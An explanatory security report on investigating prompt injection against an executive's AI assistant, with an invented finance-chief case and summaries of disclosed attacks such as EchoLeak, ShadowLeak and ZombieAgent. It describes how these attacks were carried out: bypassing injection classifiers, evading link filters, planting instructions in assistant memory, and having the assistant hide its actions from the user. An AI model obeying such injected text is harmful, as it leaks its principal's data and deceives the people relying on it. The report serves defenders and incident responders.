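# Responding to a successful prompt injection attack on a senior executive's AI assistant

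## How an attacker's text comes to act with an executive's authority

An AI assistant reads a person's data and acts for that person through tools, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a file, sending a message or booking a meeting. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. If it succeeds against a senior executive's assistant, an outsider temporarily gains the use of an account that can open much of what matters in the company. The organisation then has to find out that this happened, establish what the assistant read, sent or changed, stop it, and decide whom to tell. This is harder than cleaning up after an ordinary break-in because nobody stole a password, and every step the assistant took may have passed the company's own access checks.

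### Why a language model can take what it reads for an instruction

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The assistant's software combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails, documents or web pages the request calls for into one continuous run of text, which it passes to the model.

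*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection may be harder to fix than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and data separate. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to favour some instructions over others, marking outside material as data, or scanning that material for attacks. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

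Developers label the text a model receives to show whether it came from the user or from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels count. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. In four models, the classifiers gave a probability of only 9% to 20% that the text was tool output, though they would have identified it as such nearly every time if the label had determined how the models represented it. This confusion between roles also tracked real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A model that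 responds to how text sounds cannot be relied on to distinguish a manager's routine request to transfer funds from a stranger's potentially catastrophic one. The method requires access to a model's internals, so applying the findings to the closed models in many commercial assistants is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material the system reads while working, such as an email, document, web page or calendar invitation. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. The recruiter has not been careless. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless request is enough to trigger the attack if it leads the system to fetch the poisoned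 material.

What happens next depends on how an assistant works through a task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, write the loop down compactly. At step *t* the model selects an action *a*ₜ from the user's request *q* and the history *H*ₜ of everything done and seen so far:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *q*, *H*ₜ)

The symbol π stands for the probabilities the model gives to each possible next action. An action consists of a tool and its arguments, such as "send mail" with an address and a message. The software runs the action, receives a result *o*ₜ, adds both to the history *H*, and repeats the process. An action outside the conversation, such as opening a file or sending a message, is a tool call. The attacker cannot change *q*, but he only needs to get one contaminated result into *H*. He succeeds if the model selects an action he wanted and the software runs it, whether at the next step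 or any later one.

Wen and colleagues measured how the timing of an attacker's text affects its success on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, with no defences switched on. In four-step tasks, text that entered at the first step succeeded about 61% of the time, compared with 15% at the second step, 6% at the third and zero at the fourth. Early text stays in the history, and the model processes it again before every later action. Task length also mattered, as first-step text succeeded only 16% of the time in two-step tasks. A request to go through the morning's mail is close to the worst case on both counts, because the assistant reads the mail first and may then do a good deal of work.

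The user may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did the harmful thing and also kept it out of its closing message to the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent mail, and a spoofed marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

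Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what a single exchange allows, because contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so a half-percent success rate, though low for one email, is less reassuring when an outsider can send several hundred.

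### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

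Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name with the right to write to it, so that a customer without that right could not direct the compiler to the file.

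Like the compiler in the classical confused deputy problem, an assistant that reads an executive's mail has the executive's authority while it processes text from strangers. David C argues that the assistant's problem is harder to fix, because engineers could repair the classical deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He cites a rule from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's information. Under that rule, an assistant reading a supplier's email could do no more than the supplier could. This would work, but it would remove much of what the executive wanted the assistant for. Companies that don't accept that loss should follow David C's advice and plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

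### How the assistant comes to hold her permissions

Delegated authority means the permissions an assistant uses on behalf of the person it serves. The details differ between products, but Microsoft documents its arrangement thoroughly enough to trace how it works.

1. The executive signs in and consents to a list of permissions, or an administrator consents for everyone. Microsoft's overview of these permissions separates, for example, reading a calendar from writing to it.
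2. The identity service issues an access token, a digital pass that lets the software make requests for that user.
3. When the assistant makes a tool call, the request carries her identity with it. Microsoft describes the purpose of this "on-behalf-of" flow as passing the user's identity and permissions along the whole chain of requests, and in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* the same flow covers AI agents that act for signed-in people.
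4. The mail or file service applies two limits: the permissions the software holds, and the access the user herself has.
5. If the request falls within both, the service carries it out. Neither limit concerns whose idea the request was.

That last step is why each malicious action looks authorised: in the sense the service can test, it is authorised.

In Microsoft's example, software with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read only the files Tom can already read. Software that runs under its own identity, with no user signed in, could use the equivalent permission to read every file in the organisation. Microsoft presents the user's limit as containment in its security guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, because an attacker who injects a prompt can reach only the data that user can reach. This is reasonable comfort if the user is a junior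 clerk, but a finance chief can reach the acquisition files. The user may also have access to more than anyone intended, and Microsoft warns that overshared content increases the risk.

Human approval is the other safeguard. Microsoft says that Copilot requires a person to start or approve actions that could alter content or send it out, such as sending an email. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) describes an assistant from Anthropic that asks before sending by default, but the user may allow it to send, reply and forward without asking. Someone who bought an assistant to save time has an obvious reason to allow that. Requiring approval for outgoing mail also doesn't restrict reading, so an assistant can open a hundred confidential files before it needs anyone's consent.

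### What seniority adds

The mechanism works the same way on anyone's assistant. A senior executive's account differs mostly in what it contains, which includes board papers, deals in progress, personnel files, and legally privileged material (confidential exchanges with lawyers that a company can ordinarily refuse to hand over in litigation). The executive may also have the power to approve payments, so one assistant can have access to both the final approval for a transfer and the messages that discuss it.

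An attacker can also exploit employees' obedience to an executive. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a simulation by the security firm Barracuda. The simulated attacker took over an employee's account, used Copilot to work out who ran the company, and phished the chief executive from that account. Once inside the chief executive's mailbox, he asked Copilot to summarise recent financial mail and found a transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. He wrote to the finance team from that mailbox and asked them to change the bank details for the transfer. They made the change and sent the money. A forwarding rule kept their replies away from the chief executive.

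This was a staged exercise by a company that sells email security, and it doesn't show how often real staff would comply. The attacker had also logged in, which a prompt injector does not need to do. But its lesson for injection doesn't depend on the compliance rate. The usual advice to check the sender's address fails when the address is genuine, and few people in an accounts team like to question an instruction from a senior executive.

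When an aide shares the executive's mailbox, an odd message in the sent folder may go unquestioned because each can assume the other wrote it. Either of them may also have moved or deleted some of the evidence while tidying the mailbox. If the company has also excused the executive from ordinary controls, perhaps by letting her use a personal device or share files outside the company without review, an attacker faces the fewest obstacles in the account where an attack could do the most harm. It is hard to establish how common such exemptions are, so an investigator should check for them early instead of assuming that they do or don't exist.

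### An invented case: the finance chief's Monday

In this invented case, the finance chief of a listed company has an assistant that reads her mail, calendar and files, sends mail and invitations, and keeps a memory of her preferences between sessions. She lets it send without asking her each time. On Monday at 08:10 she asks for a summary of overnight mail. One message, from a supplier, contains hidden instructions. She gets a normal summary and goes into her first meeting, but by then the assistant has also done four other things.

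| What the assistant did | What allowed it | Why it looked ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Opened files on a planned acquisition | Her right to read them | She works on the deal |
| Put a digest of the files in a calendar invitation that an outsider can see | Her right to create invitations | She often meets outside advisers |
| Wrote a line to its own memory | The assistant's memory feature | It regularly stores notes there |
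| Mailed the accounts team new bank details for a supplier | Her right to send mail | The message came from her real address |

The first sign anyone has of a problem comes nine days later, on a Wednesday, when the accounts team queries the bank details.

The injection point is the step at which the attacker's text entered the assistant's working material, in this case when the assistant read the supplier's message. The attack chain is the sequence of actions the assistant took because of that text. Reachable data is everything the assistant could open, which here is nearly everything the executive can open. Accessed data is what it did open, including the overnight mail and the acquisition files. Disclosed data is what left the organisation, which on the facts above was the digest. An investigator who confuses these three sets of data will either frighten the board by reporting everything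 reachable or falsely reassure it by reporting only what was disclosed.

Persistence is anything that lets the attack continue after the first session ends. The memory line may be an example, since the assistant could read it again on Tuesday and every day after. A mail-forwarding rule would be another.

The company can use two kinds of record to reconstruct Monday morning, if it kept them. An audit log records who or what took each action, when, and on which resource. It need not contain the text of the exchange, and may well show only that the finance chief's account opened some files at 08:11. The content record is the stored text of prompts, responses, retrieved material and assistant memory, where the hidden instructions would appear. If enough of it was preserved, investigators can try a replay test, in which they rerun the assistant on the same inputs with and without the suspect text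 to see whether that text changes its behaviour.

Guidance on handling such an incident usually takes its stages from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Its definition of an incident includes any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Monday's events at the finance chief's company fit, because the attacker had no lawful authority to use the permissions she lawfully held. The cycle has six functions. Govern covers the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy on cyber risk, including who may order a drastic step such as switching the assistant off. Identify means understanding the current risks,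 and protect means putting safeguards in place. Nelson and colleagues class these three as preparation, which is broader than any single incident. In the invented case, they include the decision, made well before Monday, to let the assistant send mail unasked. The response itself consists of detect (finding and analysing a possible compromise), respond (acting on it) and recover (restoring what it affected). Organisations should apply lessons to all six functions as soon as anyone learns them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. At the finance chief's company, detection begins on the second Wednesday, with a question about a bank account.

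## Disclosed attacks on workplace assistants

The finance chief example is invented, but between June 2025 and January 2026 security firms published demonstrations of most of its parts on widely used assistants. They got one assistant to act on a stranger's email, another to copy private meetings into a calendar event that an outsider could read, and a third to store an attacker's instructions in its memory. None of the demonstrations produced a fraudulent payment request. In each case the researchers told the vendor first and published after the vendor had fixed the flaw, so the flaws described below no longer exist.

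### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The head of the team, Ravia (2025), gives a first-hand account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), of George Washington University, later set out the timeline and the defences that failed in *EchoLeak*.

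The attacker only had to send the victim an email. Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's mail, files and chats for relevant material, and that search can return messages from outside the company. Aim Labs wrote a long email that touched on many ordinary office topics, so that many different questions would retrieve it. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions by wording the instructions as though they were meant for the human recipient, with no mention of an AI.

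Once Copilot had retrieved the email, it picked out the most sensitive information it had available and put it into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. In the first version of the attack, the user still had to click the link. Aim Labs then made the address point to an image, because browsers load images automatically. The browser would accept images only from a list of approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch material from elsewhere. Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen something like a broken image.

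Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to click anything. The term can mislead an investigator about timing, though, because the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The message could sit in a mailbox for weeks before that, so its arrival date is only the earliest possible date of the theft. Nothing in the attack's design limited it to one question.

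The two accounts differ slightly on how much was at risk. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, meaning the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details loaded beforehand such as the user's name. Reddy and Gujral say more broadly that Copilot could be made to access internal files. Ravia's narrower description is probably more reliable, since his team built the attack. If he is right, the loss from one session could not exceed what Copilot had accessed in that session, which is far less than everything the user can reach. But the company could rely on that limit only if someone had recorded what Copilot retrieved.

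Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of the sources its answer cited. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a failure of logging and monitoring. An investigator who traced a suspicious answer back through its cited sources would miss the injection point.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025 on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the links and images in question from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

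### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo described an attack on Google's assistant Gemini in which the attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule and Gemini read the day's events, including the invitation.

Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event. It gave the user a harmless reply. The Hacker News, a security news site, quotes Miggo as saying that in many company calendar set-ups the attacker could see the new event. Miggo explains in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* that each instruction was plausible as a user request, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording had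 little to catch. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

In this attack, the assistant wrote the data to a place that outsiders were already allowed to view, much as the finance chief's assistant did with its digest of the acquisition files. Because no data went to an unfamiliar server, company software that watches for uploads to unknown sites would not have detected the leak.

This is the most promising of the published cases for an investigator, because the customer's own calendar contains both the invitation that carried the injection and the new event that contains the disclosed data. However, an organiser can usually edit or cancel an invitation after sending it, so the surviving copy may not be the one Gemini read. The new event also proves only that the attacker could have read the summary, and the calendar may not show whether they did.

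### Reprompt and what came after it

Reprompt, an attack disclosed by the data-security company Varonis, affected the consumer version of Copilot. The victim had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. Many AI services accept links that fill in and submit a question for the user, and in this case the attacker had written the question. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, Copilot treated it exactly as if the user had typed it. A plain list of the victim's prompts would therefore show the attacker's question as her own.

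Copilot had a safeguard that removed private information from web requests, but it applied only to the first request, so Varonis's attack used later ones. The attack could also continue after the victim closed the chat because her session stayed valid.

Varonis points out that investigators cannot tell from the opening prompt what the attacker later took. That prompt contained little more than a pretext for contacting a server and an instruction to act on whatever came back. Copilot sent the server a small piece of information, the server replied with the next request, and the exchange repeated. In the demonstration, the requests were for the user's name, then her location, then a summary of her last conversation. The server could also base each request on the previous answer, so an attacker who learned that the victim worked in banking could start asking about deals. In the loop described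 earlier, the opening prompt is one entry in the history *H*, and the attacker wrote the later entries during the attack.

An investigator who has only the link can tell how the attack began. To learn what data it stole, she needs the server's replies or Copilot's outgoing requests. Visiting the server afterwards is a poor substitute, because the attacker may have shut it down or set it to reply differently to a visitor who gives different answers.

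Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis said at the time that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. That was less reassuring for companies whose executives used the consumer version on their own phones, where the company would probably have no records.

In June 2026 Varonis added a note about SearchLeak, a similar attack that also began with a pre-filled prompt but worked on the search feature of the business version. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-42824, rates the flaw "critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the usual scale. The components of the score explain some of the gap. The attacker needed no account and the possible loss of confidentiality was high, but a user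 had to take some action, and the flaw did not let anyone alter data or interrupt the service. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it published the entry.

Varonis described another Copilot attack, CoSnitch, in a report of 18 August 2026. A security notice from the United Nations University (UNU), which draws on that report, advises users of the consumer version to check the assistant's memory settings every month, because poisoned instructions would appear there and people often forget to look.

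### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature spends up to half an hour reading sources, which can include a user's connected mailbox, and then writes a report. In June 2025 the security firm Radware reported to OpenAI that a single email could make the feature leak personal data from the mailbox. The email looked like routine human-resources business and could carry its instructions in invisible text. When the user asked for research on her recent mail, the agent read the attacker's message, found an employee's name and address in another email, and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a URL that contained them. None of this appeared on the user's screen.

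Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses where that last request came from. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request, so some trace of it passed through her computer. In ShadowLeak, the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, where it fetched the mail from the mail provider and opened the attacker's address. Only the user's request and, some minutes later, the finished report crossed the company's network. The company's firewall and any monitoring software on the laptop would therefore have no record of the theft, however well the security team had configured them.

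OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The fix prevented its agents from adding stolen data to a web address by stopping them from altering an address before opening it. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around the fix. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplied a set of fixed addresses, and the agent spelled out the data by choosing which ones to open and in what order. No single request contained anything confidential. To recover all of the stolen text, an investigator would need every request in the right order.

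ZombieAgent also made the attack persistent. If the user gave ChatGPT a file containing the attacker's instructions, the assistant could store them in its memory and act on them before answering any later question, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by barring the assistant from using its memory after it had used an outside connection in the same chat, but Radware found that it could still use its memory first and a connection afterward. The attacker could store an instruction to look for an email from the attacker and do what it said, and could then direct each theft weeks after the user shared the file. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter what the assistant remembered about the user, for example by adding a false medical history that led to harmful advice. Investigators who look only for stolen data would miss such changes.

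In another variant, the assistant collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker, whose server then sent the same malicious email to each one. The emails her colleagues received did not come from her account, so they would not appear in her sent folder.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. Particle.news's *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* says that OpenAI limited the agent's ability to open links from emails, with some exceptions. Particle.news is a news aggregator, and Radware's own report gives the date of the fix but no details of it.

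### Who would hold the evidence

The last two columns of this table show whether each attack would leave evidence and who would hold it. These entries are inferences from how each attack worked, because none of the researchers describes examining a real victim's records.

| Attack | Way in, and what the user did | Way out | What the customer might still have | Who else might have a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
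| EchoLeak | An email; she asked Copilot a question | Her browser loaded an image address through Teams | The email, the full text of Copilot's answer, and web traffic to Teams | Microsoft; the attacker, who received the data |
| Gemini calendar flaw | An invitation; she asked about her schedule | A new calendar event | The invitation and the new event | Google; the attacker, if he opened the event |
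| Reprompt | A link; she clicked it | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | The link, in a message or the browser's history | Microsoft; the attacker, who also wrote the later instructions |
| ShadowLeak | An email; she asked for research on her inbox | A web request from OpenAI's servers | The email, and perhaps a log of the messages the agent read | OpenAI and the mail provider; the attacker |
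| ZombieAgent | An email or shared file; she asked about her mail or gave ChatGPT the file | A series of web requests from OpenAI's servers | The email or file, and any altered memory | OpenAI and the provider of the connected service; the attacker |

The customer's evidence mostly shows how the attack started. Except in the Gemini case, the fullest record of what data left is on the attacker's server. The vendor is the next best source, so in Reprompt, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, the customer depends on whether the vendor kept the assistant's outgoing requests and will hand them over.

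EchoLeak is a partial exception, since Copilot wrote the stolen data into its own answer. If the company kept the full text of that answer, including the parts not displayed on screen, an investigator could read exactly what Copilot had prepared to send. A web traffic log that lists only the sites a browser contacted would show a visit to Microsoft Teams, which is routine on most office computers. The full web address would contain the stolen data, but the company would have it only if it inspected and stored encrypted traffic.

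Some published claims about the invisibility of these attacks go too far. KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover* repeats Radware's publicity claim that the attack generates no logs on the user's device and sends no traffic through corporate security systems, which follows from the attack's design. But when Radware announced ShadowLeak, its chief technology officer went further and said that victims had "no way" to know their data had been compromised. The attacker's email would still be in the mailbox unless someone had deleted it, and OpenAI could in principle have checked its own servers for requests to the address in that email. Radware sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits commercially if customers believe they can't detect them on their own.

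Because the vendors made these repairs on their own servers, the customer also has no installation date. An investigator needs the vendor or the researchers to say when the flaw was fixed. The investigator cannot safely treat the date a researcher reported the flaw as the start of the exposure, since the flaw existed before the researcher found it. A repair may not undo earlier harm. OpenAI's December fix blocked a way of taking data out, but it would not by itself correct a false memory that someone had planted in November.

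### How often these attacks succeed

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of ShadowLeak, and the same rate for an improved version of ZombieAgent. In the public competition described earlier, contestants succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten, even against the weakest model. The rates differ mostly because the two groups counted different things.

Radware's success rate covers only the final version of its email, while the competition's rates include failed attempts made along the way. Radware's first emails simply asked the agent to send personal data to an outside address, and they failed. So did attempts to pass the request off as the user's own. The researchers then worked out which tool the agent used to open web pages, helped by the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. After that, the agent sometimes made the web request but left out the data. Only the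 final version worked every time, and Radware doesn't say how many times it ran the test.

A defender should care about the chance that at least one attempt gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At the highest rate, 8.5%, 20 emails would give him an 83% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, so the true chance could be higher or lower. An attacker who can see his failures learns from them, and once he has a text that works, he can send it to every executive who uses the same product. But a filter that recognises his method may stop all 200 emails.

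The competition's figures also measure how readily a model follows an injected instruction, but a working attack on a product must get past its other defences too. Aim Labs had to defeat a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved image sites to get data out of Copilot. A product may therefore be hard to steal data from even if its model has a high failure rate, although EchoLeak showed that the surrounding defences can all fail in the same attack.

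None of the reports on these attacks gives a success rate for the repaired product. The closest to such a test is ZombieAgent, in which Radware attacked ChatGPT after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak. The old attack no longer worked, but a new one worked every time, so a vendor that tested its fix only against the original email would have measured no successful attacks.

### The search for real victims

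All of these cases are demonstrations. Neither the researchers nor the vendors have reported any criminal attempt to use them, and there is no confirmed loss. No executive appears in the public record of these attacks as a victim or target. Barracuda's simulated theft from a chief executive's mailbox is the closest in subject, but it did not involve prompt injection.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and say that it established prompt injection as a practical threat. By "real-world" they mean that it worked on a product in commercial use, and they say there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

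Vendors' assurances also deserve a close reading, because they differ considerably in strength. Ravia says that Aim Labs was not aware of any affected customers, and elsewhere on the same page that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's position that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral report only an absence of evidence. A vendor can truthfully say it has no evidence of an attack without having looked for one, but to establish that no customer was affected, it must have searched the relevant records in a way that could have found an attack.

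Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that passed the data on, and it knew what the attack looked like, so it was able to look for exploitation. Its denial therefore carries more weight than a customer's would. How much more depends on which records it searched and how far back they went, which the published statements don't specify. The entry for the SearchLeak flaw lists exploitation as "No" without explaining how Microsoft reached that answer. The entry has not changed since its release on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis added its note about the attack. Radware's timelines for the two ChatGPT flaws give dates for the reports and repairs but don't mention a search for earlier victims.

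A busy security team could also misread the phrase "no customer action required." In these notices, it means that the customer has no update to install. The customer may still need to search its executives' mailboxes for messages like those the researchers described.

Real attacks of this sort may well have been uncommon, because stolen passwords and ordinary fraudulent emails still work and don't require weeks of experiment against a product that the vendor may change overnight. But the absence of known victims is weak evidence for that view, because the attacks were built to go unnoticed. The Gemini user received a normal answer about her schedule and the Deep Research user received her report, so neither had any reason to call the security team. Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in a hundred noticed the attack and made it public. There would then be about a 37% chance that a hundred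 successful attacks produced no public case.

Published disclosures are also a skewed sample, because security firms choose which products to examine and seldom publish failed attempts. Aim Security, Varonis and Radware all sell defences against the dangers they describe. Their demonstrations are still good evidence that the attacks were possible, particularly where the vendor confirmed and repaired the flaw. But they don't show how often such attacks happen, and a product may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it. A company that finds a strange entry in its finance chief's calendar will learn more from its own records than from the lack of similar reports elsewhere.

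## What deployed assistants record and what can be detected from it

The finance chief's company has only the records that the assistant's maker and the company's administrators chose to keep. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best product to examine closely because Microsoft publishes the format of its audit records and outsiders have tested whether those records are complete. The records were incomplete for at least part of 2025.

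### One audit record, field by field

If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft writes an audit record each time someone uses Copilot, with no further setup. One record typically covers a prompt and its response. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023 of someone using Copilot's chat from an administrator's account.

| Field | Value in the sample | What an investigator can do with it |
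|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 02:11:55 on 14 December 2023 | Put the exchange in order with other events |
| UserId and ClientIP | The administrator's account and a network address | See whose authority Copilot used and where the request came from |
| AppHost | Bing | Tell which form of Copilot it was, here the general chat and not the one inside Word or Outlook |
| ThreadId | A long code | Find other exchanges in the same conversation |
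| Messages | Two numbers, one marked as the prompt | Look up the text of the exchange somewhere else |
| AISystemPlugin | BingWebSearch | Learn that Copilot consulted the public web |
| AccessedResources | "Document1.docx", its address, its sensitivity label and the action "Read" | List what Copilot opened |

In the finance chief's case, the user field would contain her name for everything the assistant did on Monday morning, so investigators couldn't use it to distinguish her actions from the attacker's.

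AccessedResources is the closest thing in the record to a list of the data Copilot accessed. According to Microsoft's current documentation, it covers emails as well as files, and each entry shows whether Copilot read, created or modified the item. A Status entry shows whether the action succeeded, which helps the investigator separate accessed data from data that was only reachable. A file that Copilot tried and failed to open counts only as reachable.

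The AccessedResources list can also omit relevant documents. In Microsoft's other sample, someone used Copilot in Word while "AboutElephants.docx" was open. AccessedResources is empty, and the document appears instead under Contexts, a field that records where the user was working at the time. An investigator who checked only AccessedResources would miss the document Copilot was most likely working on.

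Two further entries concern prompt injection. XPIADetected is true for each resource in which Microsoft's software found an injection. (XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.) JailbreakDetected marks each prompt that looks like an attempt to get the model to break its rules. For the finance chief, the useful flag would be XPIADetected on the supplier's message. JailbreakDetected would probably be false, because her request for a summary of her mail was innocent. It is the relevant flag for attacks that start from a pre-filled prompt, such as SearchLeak.

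An older copy of Microsoft's documentation doesn't list XPIADetected or Status, which suggests Microsoft added them fairly recently. If so, an old record without the flag doesn't mean Microsoft scanned the file and found it clean.

### Where Microsoft keeps the text

Microsoft's staff have published conflicting descriptions of whether the audit log contains what people typed. In *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, a post on Microsoft's community site, Lepakshi (2025) lists "prompt content" among the things the log captures, but warns under "Known Gaps" that investigators who query this data won't see the prompt or the response. In its March 2026 playbook, Microsoft also promises a "detailed prompt" trail from the audit logs.

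The current documentation contradicts both statements. The Messages field holds identification numbers and a marker for which message was the prompt. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the audit log omits the transcript and keeps only its thread number. TechInformed quotes this sentence from Microsoft's June 2026 playbook: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." The confusion probably arose because Microsoft sells the audit log and the tools that do show prompts under one product name, Purview.

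A company therefore has to look in several places.

| Place | What it can provide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | User, time, application, resources and flags | No text of the exchange |
| eDiscovery, a search tool for legal evidence | Prompts, responses and assistant memory | A retention policy may already have deleted them |
| DSPM for AI, a tool for overseeing staff use of AI | Prompts and responses next to the matching event | Needs the right permissions and policies |
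| Copilot's export interface | Prompts, responses and the resources Copilot used, for one user at a time | Someone has to run the export |
| Sentinel, a service for searching security logs | A copy of the audit records, with longer storage | Extra cost, and still no text |

Even these tools may not show the text of every exchange. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that some responses had a blank preview in the copies of exchanges that Microsoft stores in a user's mailbox. The full text was there, but in an encoding that a person can't read without converting it, so an investigator in a hurry could mistake the response for an empty one. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft says only that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the text.

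Administrators can also set Purview to keep Copilot conversations for zero days. The audit record would then show that an exchange took place at 08:10 on Monday and include the ID of text that no longer exists.

None of these places necessarily has a copy of the attacker's message as Copilot read it. AccessedResources points to the email or file. If someone has since edited the file or deleted the email, the reference no longer leads to what Copilot read, which also limits any later replay test.

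### The June 2026 playbook

In June 2026, Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a guide to investigating Copilot and its Azure AI services. The guide describes its method as a sequence of scope, context and signal.

Scope means who used the assistant, when, and through which service. At the finance chief's company, the investigator would start from the email about bank details, which gives a name and a time, and pull every Copilot record for her account around 08:10 on that Monday. Context means what the assistant touched and whether that fits the person's normal work. According to TechInformed, investigators following the playbook use the listed files, emails and calendar items to work out the "blast radius", and check anything unusual against the company's labels for sensitive data. Signal, the last step, means looking at flags and alerts and judging them against the activity around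 them.

This order is sensible because an investigator who starts from a flag knows that software marked something as suspicious, but not whether the assistant acted on it. However, starting with scope assumes that somebody has already identified a person and a time. Nobody had any reason to single out the finance chief or that Monday until the accounts team asked its question.

The combined records may not be enough to tell whether an executive's assistant was compromised, although Microsoft says they let investigators establish what happened and whether it was normal use, a breach of policy or a sign of compromise. For example, if an instruction hidden in a supplier's email made Copilot open several acquisition files, the metadata could show that it read the email and then the files within the same minute. The metadata would look much the same if the finance chief had asked how the supplier's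 price rise affected the deal. The investigator needs the text of her request to tell the two apart.

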